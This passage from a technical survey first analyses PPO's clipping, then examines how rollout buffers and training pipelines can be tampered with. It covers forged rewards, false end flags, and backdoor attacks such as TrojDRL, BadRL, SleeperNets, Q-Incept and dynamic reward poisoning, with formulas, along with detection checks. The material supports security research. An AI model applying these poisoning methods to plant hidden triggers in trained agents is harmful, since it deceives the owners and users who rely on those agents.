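Here $L_t^{\text{CLIP}}$ is the clipped objective for one step, and $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is the critic's target. $S$ is the entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is 0.69 for an even split between two corridors and 0.33 for a 90–10 split. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the two extra terms. Most code minimizes the negative of this objective, which is called the loss.

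ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) documents how OpenAI's reference code carries out the algorithm:

1. Run the current policy in $N$ copies of the environment for $T$ steps each, and store the results.
2. Compute the advantages with generalized advantage estimation, and add the critic's values to get its targets.
3. Shuffle the $NT$ steps and divide them into minibatches.
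4. For each minibatch, normalize the advantages, compute the ratios and take one gradient step on the full loss. If the gradient's overall length exceeds 0.5, scale it down to 0.5 first.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $K$ passes over the data, or epochs.
6. Discard the batch and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

In the reference settings for simulated robots, one environment supplies 2,048 steps per batch. The code divides these into 32 minibatches of 64 and goes through them ten times, for a total of 320 gradient steps. The ratios are all exactly 1 only at the first gradient step.

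### Does clipping keep the policy close?

PPO's clip removes a sample's gradient once the ratio has left the band, but it neither stops the step that takes the ratio out nor pulls it back afterwards. This is weaker than keeping the new policy near the old one, which many descriptions of PPO say the clip does. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the first step is identical to a step without clipping, so its size depends on the optimizer and the steepness of the objective. On a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios consistently went outside the band, but the average KL divergence stayed about as low as TRPO's limit would have required.

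Wang and colleagues found probability ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the upper edge of the clipping range was 1.2. All samples share the network's weights, so gradients from other samples can keep pushing a sample's ratio outward after its own gradient has vanished. Momentum, which carries the direction of earlier optimizer steps into later ones, can have the same effect. Across a million samples, the conditions for such a push held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task.

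They also proved that the rest of the distribution can change greatly even when the ratio for a stored action stays inside the band. Suppose the robot turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with 0.4 and drives ahead to the stairs with 0.1. An update changes these to 0.5, almost 0 and 0.5. The ratio for a stored left turn is still 1, although driving to the stairs has become five times as likely. Their version of PPO tests the KL divergence instead of the ratio, and adds a "rollback" that reverses the gradient outside the limit.

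If clipping does not enforce closeness, it might still explain PPO's success. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by separating the algorithm from the details of its code, such as reward scaling, the initial weights and a gradually falling learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each average score:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with its usual code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
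| PPO without those details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping, details tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO-style details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The code details made more difference than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Without clipping, PPO did about as well on two tasks and 13% worse on Walker2d. The unclipped version did much worse in the original paper, scoring −0.39, but there it used the same learning rate as the other versions. Engstrom and colleagues tuned their learning rates, and the one for their unclipped version was between five and seven and a half times smaller than PPO's. Small steps can evidently keep a policy close to the previous one without clipping. Details also matter in OpenAI's own code. A post on the ICLR Blog Track lists scores of about 275, 114 and 409 for three versions of it on the Atari game Breakout.

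A much larger study found stronger evidence for clipping. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Of the six objectives they compared, PPO's was the best on four robots and among the best on the fifth. The ordinary policy gradient did worse on every robot, probably because it is unsuited to repeated passes over old data. They chose settings at random, which favors methods that work well even when poorly tuned, but PPO still did best on the two hardest robots when every method had its best setting.

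Together, these results suggest that reusing data requires some limit on how fast the policy changes, and that clipping provides a loose limit, takes little computation, and tolerates imperfect tuning. Clipping does not guarantee a limit on how much the probability of any single action changes in a given state.

### Changes for language models

In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the text so far. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) calls clipping a central component of modern reinforcement learning for these models. But a fixed upper limit on the probability ratio restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and most of the many thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are very unlikely at any moment. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.9 can never reach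 the limit, because even a probability of 1 would give a ratio of only 1.11.

*DAPO* (2025) uses separate lower and upper limits, $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that the higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens gain probability, so the model keeps exploring. *BandPO* (2026) gives one formula that covers both these limits and those of GRPO, a method without a critic, as the special case $\epsilon_{\text{low}} = \epsilon_{\text{high}}$. The higher upper limit applies to any rare token with a positive advantage, even if that advantage comes from a false reward.

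According to *EPIC* (2026), GSPO clips one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, instead of clipping each token's ratio separately. If a three-token response has ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, their geometric mean is about 1.06. With a positive advantage and a band of 0.2, PPO would drop the first token's gradient, while GSPO with the same band would keep all three. Using a single ratio makes training numerically more stable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. But because every token gets the same ratio, a large change in one token's probability may barely change that ratio in a long response.

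*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes PPO's use of the probability ratio $w$ to limit policy changes. The total variation divergence, which measures how much probability has moved, is half the average of $|w-1|$ over all the tokens the old policy might have produced. PPO checks $|w-1|$ only for the sampled token, which gives a very noisy estimate of this divergence. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 even though its probability changes by only 0.0009, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.75 stays inside the clipping range despite a change of 0.15.

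In November 2026, *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* questioned whether training needs the ratio, since computing it takes extra memory and time. The paper describes clipping as a way to discourage large changes in the policy and to avoid samples with large ratios, which make the gradient noisy. Clipping avoids these samples only when the advantage is positive. With an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 10, PPO's objective is −20 and the gradient is not clipped.

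### What clipping does to a corrupted sample

Inside the band, a sample contributes $w_t \hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to the gradient. The clip, which was never meant as a security measure, applies to the ratio $w_t$. Nothing in the objective limits the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is calculated from the rewards and so changes when a reward is forged. If someone alters a reward so that an advantage becomes 100 instead of 2, the sample's contribution is fifty times as large until its ratio leaves the band.

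The clip has no effect on the first gradient step, because every ratio is 1 at that point. (An altered observation or action can make a ratio differ from 1 here, which the owner can check.) For example, with two equally likely actions, a learning rate of 1 and an advantage of +2 for the chosen action, the chosen action's logit rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1. The chosen action's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.88, so its ratio becomes 1.76, far above the clip's upper edge of 1.2. In practice, the first step is small because the learning rate is much smaller than 1.

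Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, found that a few extreme samples increasingly dominated PPO's gradients during training on eight simulated robot tasks. At the first step on each batch, extreme advantages were the only cause. In later steps, extreme ratios also contributed. PPO's clipping largely offset the effect of the ratios but did not change the advantages. Capping the large negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved agents' performance on five of the eight tasks. These experiments involved no attacker, but clipping would also leave a forged advantage unchanged.

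The clip roughly limits how much a corrupted sample can change the policy within one batch. The sample stops raising its action's probability once that action has become 20% more likely. The next batch then starts from the updated policy, with all ratios back at 1. An action that gains 20% per batch goes from a probability of 0.05 to above 0.9 in 16 batches, and a million-step run with 2,048 steps per batch has 488 batches. The clip therefore hinders an attacker who can alter only a single batch, but not one with lasting access. It also limits clean samples in the same way, so it does not single out corrupted data.

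Some implementations also clip the critic, so that moving its estimate for a state by more than $\epsilon$ within one batch does little to reduce the loss. This can prolong the effect of a large forged reward, because the estimate takes longer to reflect the reward and the advantage stays high in the meantime. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clipping the critic hurt performance anyway, and recommend leaving it out.

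### One extreme reward and the rest of the batch

Normalization does act on the advantages. For each minibatch, the reference code subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that half of the 64 samples have an advantage of +1 and half −1, so that normalization changes nothing. Someone then alters a reward so that one of the +1 values becomes +100. The mean rises to 1.55 and the standard deviation to 12.4:

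| Samples | Original advantage | Normalized before the change | Normalized after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | +1 | +1 | −0.04 |
| 32 | −1 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +1, altered to +100 | +1 | +7.91 |

The gap between good and bad actions has shrunk from 2 to 0.16, so the unaltered samples carry about a twelfth of their former signal. The altered sample, one of 64, now has half of the total weight. The good actions also have slightly negative values, but this shift matters less because it acts much like a baseline.

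Normalization also limits the outlier to at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ in a minibatch of $n$ samples, which is 7.94 for 64 samples. Raising the forged advantage from 100 to 10,000 would hardly increase its weight, but would reduce the gap among the clean samples to less than 0.002. An extreme reward is therefore better suited to disrupting training than to planting a backdoor, which has to leave normal performance intact.

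The damage can spread beyond one minibatch. Generalized advantage estimation passes part of a forged reward back to earlier steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage ten steps earlier still includes 54% of the forged reward. PPO then shuffles the steps, so these inflated advantages end up in many minibatches and shrink the signal from genuine rewards in each.

An owner could switch off advantage normalization, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made little difference to ordinary performance, but the forged advantage would then enter the gradient at full size. Gradient-norm clipping would shorten the combined step without changing its direction, which the forged sample would still dominate. Reward clipping is a separate operation that limits rewards before the code computes advantages.

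Garg and colleagues tried a remedy from robust statistics. They divided the samples into blocks, computed a gradient for each block and took the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the block gradients. A few extreme samples can distort only a few blocks, so they have little influence on the median. With this method and no clipping, agents came close to standard PPO's performance on seven of the eight tasks. The method should limit the effect of a single huge forged reward, but it offers much less protection against modest changes present in most of the blocks, because the median then moves with them.

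## What the rollout buffer holds and who can change it

PPO's clip and the median of block gradients both use the stored data without checking it. That data reaches the update through a chain of programs, often written by different developers, and any program in the chain can change what the policy learns.

### One step from simulator to minibatch

When an agent plays the Atari game Breakout, small programs called wrappers convert the emulator's 210 by 160 pixel frames before they reach the agent. ICLR Blog Track lists the wrappers in OpenAI's reference code. One repeats each action for four frames, adds up the rewards and keeps the larger value of each pixel from the last two frames. Others shrink the picture to 84 by 84 gray pixels and stack it with the previous three, so that the agent can tell which way the ball is moving. The reward wrapper keeps only the sign of a reward, so a brick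 worth seven points earns a reward of 1. Another wrapper marks the loss of a life as the end of an episode, although the game continues.

For simulated robots, the wrappers rescale each observation with running statistics and divide each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. They usually clip both results to the range −10 to 10.

The effect of a forged reward therefore depends on where it enters. A reward of 100 forged inside the Breakout emulator reaches the buffer as 1, while the same reward forged after the wrappers reaches it as 100. On a robot task, a huge reward forged before the scaling step also inflates the running standard deviation, which shrinks genuine rewards in later rollouts.

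Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library, shows the rest of the path. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, one step of collection runs as follows:

1. The networks take the current observation and return an action, the logarithm of its probability and a value estimate.
2. If actions are continuous, the code makes a copy of the action that fits the environment's limits and sends the copy to the environment.
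3. The environment returns a new observation, a reward and an end flag.
4. The code passes its working variables to a callback, an add-on that can log progress or stop training.
5. If the episode ended only because it ran out of time, the code adds the discounted value of the final state to the reward.
6. The buffer stores the step.

When the rollout is complete, the code estimates the value of the last observation and computes the advantages. PPO then shuffles the steps into minibatches.

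The time-limit correction can make a stored reward differ from the environment's reward without any tampering. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a final state worth 20, a reward of 1 is stored as 20.8. OpenAI's reference code omits this correction, so an owner who compares the buffer with a simulator's log has to know which implementation filled the buffer. The callback runs between the environment and the buffer and has access to the reward array itself, so an owner who uses a third-party logging tool as a callback has to trust it as much as the simulator.

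### The stored fields

Each entry in the buffer has six fields. PettingZoo's *CleanRL*, a tutorial on training several agents at once, sets up an array for each field, and Legged Robotics' documentation for a robot-training library describes the same fields.

| Field | What writes it | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Simulator and wrappers | Both networks, once during collection and again during the update |
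| Action | Policy | Environment, then the policy update |
| Reward | Simulator or the owner's reward code, then wrappers and the time-limit correction | Advantage computation |
| End flag | Simulator or a wrapper | Advantage computation |
| Value estimate | Critic | Advantage computation |
| Log-probability of the action | Policy | Probability ratio |

The training code later computes the advantage and the critic's target and stores them in the buffer. The update doesn't use the rewards and end flags after that, so changing a stored reward has no effect, while changing a stored advantage has its full effect. Stable-Baselines3 computes the advantages immediately after the last environment step, which leaves little time to change the stored rewards once the rollout is complete.

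End flags look like bookkeeping, but they can reverse the direction of learning. In the earlier three-step episode, the rewards were 0, 0 and 1, and the first two actions had advantages of 0.230 and 0.264. Suppose that a false flag ends the episode after the second step. The advantage calculation no longer connects those two actions with the final reward:

$$\hat{A}_1 = 0 - 0.6 = -0.6$$

$$\hat{A}_0 = 0.04 + 0.72 \times (-0.6) \approx -0.39$$

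Both actions now look like mistakes, although every reward in the record is genuine. An owner who protects only the rewards is still vulnerable to this attack.

### Separate collectors and learners

On a single machine, all six fields can stay in one program's memory. Large training runs divide the work between collectors and a learner. The collectors run copies of the policy in many simulators and send the results to the learner, which updates the policy and sends back new weights. For example, the PPO trainer in PyTorch's documentation adds data to a buffer, draws minibatches from it and then sends the new policy weights to a separate collector object. rlightning uses Ray, a system that runs Python programs across many machines. The on-policy buffer in rlightning supports sampling from several machines and clears its data afterwards.

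Language models need far more entries per episode. In NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the critic estimates a value for every token, so a 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 value estimates. An owner can start this training on one computer or through Slurm, which assigns a cluster's machines to jobs.

Splitting collection and training across machines increases the number of people and programs that can change a rollout. They include the administrators of the collector machines, the job scheduler, and the code that packs data into network messages and unpacks it. The training machine also sends policy weights to the collectors, and anyone who changes those weights in transit controls which policy produces the next batch.

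### Kinds of access

With inner-loop access, an attacker can change data one step at a time while the agent interacts with its environment. The attacker can add the yellow sticker to the robot's camera image, wait for the robot's choice and then set the reward. Some attacks also replace the action before the environment carries it out. The attacker has to decide whether to tamper with a step before seeing the steps that follow.

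Outer-loop access lets the attacker change finished trajectories before the update. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun and colleagues) introduced the distinction between inner-loop and outer-loop access, and its attack changes stored observations and rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) added Q-Incept, which also changes stored actions. If the robot turned left and reached the loading bay, Q-Incept might change the record to show that it saw a sticker, drove ahead and reached the bay.

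Standard PPO code collects a fixed number of steps whether or not an episode has ended, so the term "finished trajectory" can be misleading. With the reference Atari settings, the buffer holds 128 steps from each of eight games, while a single game can last 100,000 steps. Someone reading one such buffer therefore sees at most the 127 steps that follow any action.

Inner-loop and outer-loop access differ in when the change happens, which is separate from where the attacker gets in. The attacker may get in through a component of the training software, as in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, where a malicious rollout buffer corrupts every model the owner trains with it. The attacker may also use the simulator, which gives a form of inner-loop access. Common robot simulators receive actions and return states, while the owner's code computes the rewards, but Rathbun and colleagues show in *Beware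 Untrusted Simulators* that a simulator can plant a backdoor without reading or changing any reward. Finally, an attacker may obtain the finished weights and edit them without touching the training data.

| Access | Can read | Can change | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-loop | Current and earlier steps | Observation before the agent acts, action before it takes effect, reward | Outcomes of later steps |
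| Outer-loop | All steps of a finished trajectory | Stored observations, actions and rewards | What actually happened in the environment |
| Corrupted component | Data that pass through the component | The same data | Data that bypass the component |
| Corrupted simulator | Actions and the simulator's own states | Observations and transitions | Rewards computed elsewhere, networks, buffer |
| Finished weights | The trained network | The trained network | Training data |

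The last column lists the access each attack does not need, though an attacker may have some of that access in practice. An ordinary Python package runs with the same permissions as the program that imports it, so a malicious simulator installed as a package might also reach the buffer. To prevent this, the owner has to run the simulator in an isolated process or on another machine, and let it exchange only actions and observations with the training code.

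Rathbun and colleagues describe the difficulty of outer-loop access differently across their papers. *SleeperNets* assumes that the attacker has already broken into the training machine, and argues that inner-loop attacks require the same break-in. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes outer-loop attacks as more invasive, because they often need malware that can reach the machine's memory. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* considers direct manipulation of memory impractical outside academic settings. These descriptions differ because they assume attackers with different initial access. Altering a finished rollout is no harder than altering single steps for someone who already controls the training machine. But a malicious simulator provides inner-loop access without a break-in, because the owner installs it voluntarily.

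Tampering with finished weights leaves no trace in the buffer, so it needs a separate defence. The owner can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, when training ends and compare it with the hash of the deployed file. A match rules out later changes to the file but does not show whether the training data was poisoned.

### How long an altered entry lasts

PPO's buffer is short-lived, but PPO can use each entry at least as many times as DQN does. With the reference settings for robots, PPO uses every stored step ten times within one update. With its standard Atari settings, DQN keeps a million steps and draws 32 of them after every four new ones, so it uses an average entry $32/4 = 8$ times, spread across a million new steps.

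An altered entry in a replay buffer can keep influencing training long after the attacker has lost access. An attacker on PPO has to keep their access, although they may not need to tamper with every batch. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues skipped the tampering whenever the measured attack success rate was 100%, which reduced the poisoning rate on Breakout to 0.001%. They still needed access to the agent to measure the success rate and to resume tampering if it fell.

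Q-Incept trains its own network alongside the victim's. On a desktop machine with two graphics cards, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets. An owner who knows the normal speed of a training run might notice a slowdown of this size.

Long storage also has a drawback for the attacker, because an alteration that suited an early policy may be less effective later. So when Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept on DQN, they altered entries after the learner drew them from the replay buffer. The attack success rate on the Atari game Q\*bert was 92.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, compared with 100% against PPO at 0.3%. This version of the attack also requires continued access, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single early intrusion into a replay buffer would be enough.

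Clearing PPO's buffer doesn't undo an attack, because the network weights, the optimizer's momentum and the running statistics for observations and rewards carry over from one rollout to the next. An owner who discovers tampering should restore all of them from a copy saved before it began.

### Checking the stored probabilities

The owner can use the stored probability to test part of the record. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* computes the probability ratio from the new and stored log-probabilities. According to a comment in the code, this ratio "should be one at the first iteration", before any gradient step has changed the policy.

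Suppose that the robot's policy turns left with probability 0.9, turns right with 0.05 and drives ahead with 0.05. The robot turns left, and the buffer stores $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$. Someone then changes the stored action to "ahead" but leaves the log-probability alone. Before the first gradient step, the learner computes $\log 0.05 \approx -2.996$ for the altered action, and the ratio is

$$w = e^{-2.996 - (-0.105)} = \frac{0.05}{0.9} \approx 0.056$$

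In an untouched synchronous buffer, where collection stops during each update, every ratio should be 1 apart from rounding.

The check can also reveal a trigger that someone added to a stored observation. Early in training, the network may hardly react to the sticker, so the ratio stays close to 1. Once the backdoor has formed, the policy might turn left with probability 0.01 when the sticker is present. A genuine left turn with a sticker added afterwards would then have a ratio of $0.01/0.9 \approx 0.011$. The check becomes more sensitive as the backdoor gets stronger, so it is useful for stopping a run but may miss the first alterations.

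Ordinary training code does not run this check on the whole buffer, because it evaluates only the first minibatch with the original weights. With the reference settings for robots, the owner needs a separate pass over all 2,048 steps before training on any of them. That pass should report the largest deviation as well as the average, because a single altered action barely changes the average. The reference code logs the average of $-\log w$ as an estimate of the KL divergence, and the altered action above would add only $2.89/2048 \approx 0.0014$ to that average over the buffer.

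Careless bookkeeping can cause false alarms. Suppose a robot's policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws 1.5, but the motor accepts at most 1. If the code stored 1 as the action but kept the log-probability of 1.5, the ratio would be about 1.87 even without an attacker. The reference code avoids this by storing the original action. The check also has to run the network in the same mode as during collection, since dropout would change the probabilities.

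In the same pass, the owner can recompute the critic's values and the advantages, which would expose direct changes to either. In Atari, where each observation stacks four frames, the owner can also compare consecutive observations from the same episode, which share three frames. *SleeperNets* puts its trigger in all four frames of an altered observation, so if the next observation lacks the trigger, the shared frames no longer match.

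It is unclear whether the published outer-loop experiments would pass the probability check, because *SleeperNets* and the Q-Incept paper both describe a trajectory as a list of states, actions and rewards, and neither specifies what the attack does to the stored probabilities. Q-Incept changed the action in about half of the steps it altered, and in about 87% of them by the end of training on a network-defence task. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a batch of 1,024 steps would contain about three altered steps, one or two of them with a changed action. If the stored probabilities stayed the same, the check could have detected many of the altered steps before the update.

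If the altered "ahead" action has a positive advantage, its ratio of 0.056 gives it about one eighteenth of its normal weight in the first gradient step. If the attacker cannot rewrite the stored probability, it would therefore expose a changed action and, in a case like this, weaken its effect.

### What the probability check misses

The probability of an action does not depend on the reward that followed, so a forged reward or end flag leaves the ratio at 1. The owner needs an independent record from the environment to detect the forgery. Changes made before the agent acts also leave no mismatch. If an attacker adds the sticker to the live camera picture, the robot chooses its action with the sticker in view, so the stored probability is correct. The check misses malicious simulators for the same reason.

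In asynchronous systems, collectors keep working while the learner updates the policy, so mismatches occur even without tampering. If a collector is still using older weights, its actions arrive with ratios other than 1. To check them, the learner needs the version number of the policy that chose them and a saved copy of that policy's weights. Small differences can remain even then. Language-model systems, for example, often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The owner has to measure this normal variation before choosing an alarm threshold.

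A check that runs on a compromised machine is also open to attack, since the intruder may be able to change the stored probabilities or the checking program. It is safer to send a copy of each record, as soon as it is created, to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits. A third machine can then compare this log with the data the learner used. This would reveal later changes to any field, including rewards. It would not reveal false data from a collector that was already compromised when it wrote the record, so training on rollouts from untrusted machines needs further checks.

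### Security failures in training software

Attackers have already compromised the kind of software that these training runs depend on. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version needed a genuine package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but the standard installer gave priority to PyPI. People who used that installer to install the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 could receive the malicious package, which collected system information and files, including login keys, and sent them to an outside server. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

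*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* cites torchtriton as evidence that attacks through software components are practical. It also cites AIJacking, in which an attacker takes over the abandoned name of a renamed project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Another attack it cites is a malicious change to a Linux compression library, discovered in 2024, that could let an intruder run commands on other people's machines. Security engineers also call this change a backdoor, but it gives access to a computer and is unrelated to a trained policy's behaviour.

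Ray clusters have been a more direct target. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent about seven months breaking into clusters exposed to the internet. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it had designed Ray for closed networks. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, and the exposed machines held passwords and access keys. Anyone who can submit jobs to a cluster can run code on the machines that hold its rollouts, which could be enough for an outer-loop attack.

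Some of the inference servers that generate text for language-model training have exchanged data in Python's pickle format, which can run commands when a program unpacks it. If such a server accepts messages from an untrusted network, an attacker can take control of it. Meta fixed a flaw like this in its Llama Stack software in 2024. In November 2025, Oligo reported that developers had copied similar code into several other projects, including vLLM and SGLang, which many reinforcement-learning systems use to produce rollouts. The report described vulnerabilities rather than known break-ins.

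None of these cases is evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent. The thefts and the mining show that outsiders can reach training machines, but these intruders took data and computing power and did not need to know what the victims were training. Evidence of a planted backdoor would include a trigger that reliably changes a trained agent's action and records that trace this behaviour to tampering. Such records may be hard to find because, unless the owner archives every rollout, the altered data will be gone before anyone has reason to look for them.

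## Planting a backdoor by changing rewards

PPO raises the probability of any action with a positive stored advantage. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs records in which the trigger is present and the target action looks better than the alternatives. The first attacks on Atari agents used the same bonus and penalty in every triggered state. This works when the target action reduces the agent's later rewards in the episode only slightly, but can fail when it reduces them a lot.

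### A fixed bonus and penalty

TrojDRL, the attack that Kiourti and colleagues tested on six Atari games, puts a patch of three by three pixels in a corner of the picture at regular intervals during training. If the agent takes the target action while the patch is there, the attack sets the reward to 1. For any other action it sets the reward to −1. This is static reward poisoning. In its general form, with a constant $c$ that the attacker chooses in advance, the reward in a triggered state is

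$$R'(\delta(s), a) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } a = a^+ \\ -c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty keeps the critic from learning that triggered states are good whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent takes the target action with probability $p$ when it sees the trigger, and later rewards don't depend on this choice. The average reward is then $2p-1$, so the target action has an advantage of $1-(2p-1) = 2(1-p)$. This advantage is 1.5 when $p = 0.25$ and 0.2 when $p = 0.9$.

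An agent that rarely tries the target action rarely receives the bonus. A stronger version of TrojDRL avoids this problem by replacing the agent's action with the target action half the time and with another action the other half. An untargeted version forces random actions and rewards them all, which teaches the agent to act almost randomly when it sees the patch.

The targeted attacks altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. With the patch present, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. On Breakout with the patch on screen, a normally trained agent lasted an average of 723 states before losing a life, while the backdoored agents lasted between 20 and 26. All the agents learned with an actor-critic method that lacks PPO's clipping.

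Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, tried to achieve the same with fewer alterations. Many moments in Breakout are a poor use of the trigger, because a wrong move while the ball is far away costs nothing. Their attack first estimates how much the agent would lose by taking the target action instead of the best one:

$$Q^*(s, a^*) - Q^*(s, a^+)$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action in the original task and $Q^*$ is the expected return under the best policy. The attack alters only states where this loss is among the largest seen so far. It sets the bonus to the smallest positive reward in the game, and adjusts the trigger's appearance so that learning the backdoor changes the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game. The attacker needs a simulator of the owner's task to estimate the losses. Cui and colleagues call their attack black-box, but Rathbun and colleagues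 point out that adjusting the trigger also requires the gradients of the agent's policy network.

BadRL achieved a 100% success rate on four Atari games with 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps altered. With the same number of alterations, TrojDRL reached 99% on Pong but between 16% and 35% on the other three. Cui and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on Breakout, and compared the adjusted trigger with a hand-made one:

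| Poisoning rate | Success, adjusted trigger | Normal performance, adjusted trigger | Success, hand-made trigger | Normal performance, hand-made trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 98% |
| 0.03% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 84% |
| 0.3% | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0.2% |

Normal performance is the agent's score without the trigger, relative to the score of a normally trained agent. At the highest rate, both backdoors worked every time, but the agents played so badly without the trigger that any owner would have noticed.

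Cui and colleagues also prove that a policy with both of the attacker's desired properties exists, provided that triggered states never occur naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. The proof constructs an altered task that swaps the rewards and consequences of the target action with those of the best action. The attack uses a fixed reward instead of building that task, so the proof does not show that the attack will succeed.

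### Two tasks that defeat fixed rewards

BadRL chooses the states where the target action does the most harm. These are also the states where a fixed bonus must offset the largest loss of future reward. Rathbun and colleagues built a counterexample from this weakness. In their small task, the target action ends the episode, and the other action leads to a state where the agent earns $c$ on every later step.

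Take $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The later state is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. In the triggered starting state, static poisoning gives these returns:

$$\text{target action: } 1 \qquad \text{other action: } -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$$

The agent learns to ignore the target action despite the bonus. With discount factor $\gamma$, the other action returns $-c + \gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than $c$ whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. The published proof gives a threshold of 1/2 because it doesn't discount the first future reward, but the conclusion is the same.

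The result shows that each constant $c$ is defeated by some task whose rewards grow with $c$, but not that a single task defeats every constant. If the later state stays worth 10, for example, the attacker can raise the bonus and penalty to 5, and the returns become 5 and 4. But large bonuses can change what the agent does when the trigger is absent, as the second counterexample shows.

That task has the fast and slow routes described earlier. Write $\beta$ for the poisoning rate, and let reaching the finish also earn $c$. If the agent always takes the target action when it sees the trigger, the routes return

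$$\text{fast: } \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c \qquad \text{slow: } \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c$$

Under the attack, the slow route is better when $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $c = 1$ and a fifth of states triggered, the slow route returns 1.07 and the fast route returns 0.99. Without the attack, the slow route would return 0.73 and the fast route 0.81.

Real attacks use much lower poisoning rates. At 0.5%, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.995. The condition is easier to meet if the bonus is larger than the reward for finishing. With a finishing reward of $F$, the slow route wins when

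$$\beta c > (1-\gamma) F$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.5% and $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus just over twice the finishing reward is enough.

TrojDRL's results on the car-racing game fit this trade-off. With the smaller of two constants, the version of the attack that doesn't change actions had a success rate of 18%, and the agent earned 96% of a clean agent's return. The larger constant produced the 73% success rate and the conspicuously bad driving described earlier.

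### Cancelling the future

Dynamic reward poisoning adapts the altered reward to each state. The attacker rewards the target action and subtracts whatever the agent can expect to earn afterwards:

$$R'(\delta(s), a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the agent's current policy in the altered task.

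In the example, the target action ends the episode, so there is no future value to subtract and its reward is 1. The other action now earns $0 - 0.9 \times 10 = -9$, and the later state brings back exactly what the attacker took away:

$$\text{target action: } 1 \qquad \text{other action: } -9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$$

The same cancellation happens in every triggered state. The value of a state is the average, over actions and next states, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With $T'$ for the altered task's transition rule, this gives

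$$V(\delta(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \delta(s)) \sum_{s'} T'(s' \mid \delta(s), a)\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The last two terms cancel. The transition probabilities add up to 1, and only the target action contributes, so

$$V(\delta(s)) = \pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$$

The value of a triggered state is therefore the probability that the agent takes the target action there. It doesn't depend on the action's consequences, so an agent that drives towards the stairs gets full credit even if it falls down them.

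If the agent in the example takes the target action half the time, static and dynamic poisoning give that action advantages of opposite sign. Static poisoning makes the triggered state worth 4.5, so the target action's advantage is $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$, and every record of the action in that state lowers its probability. Dynamic poisoning makes the state worth 0.5, so the advantage is $+0.5$.

### The effect on earlier steps

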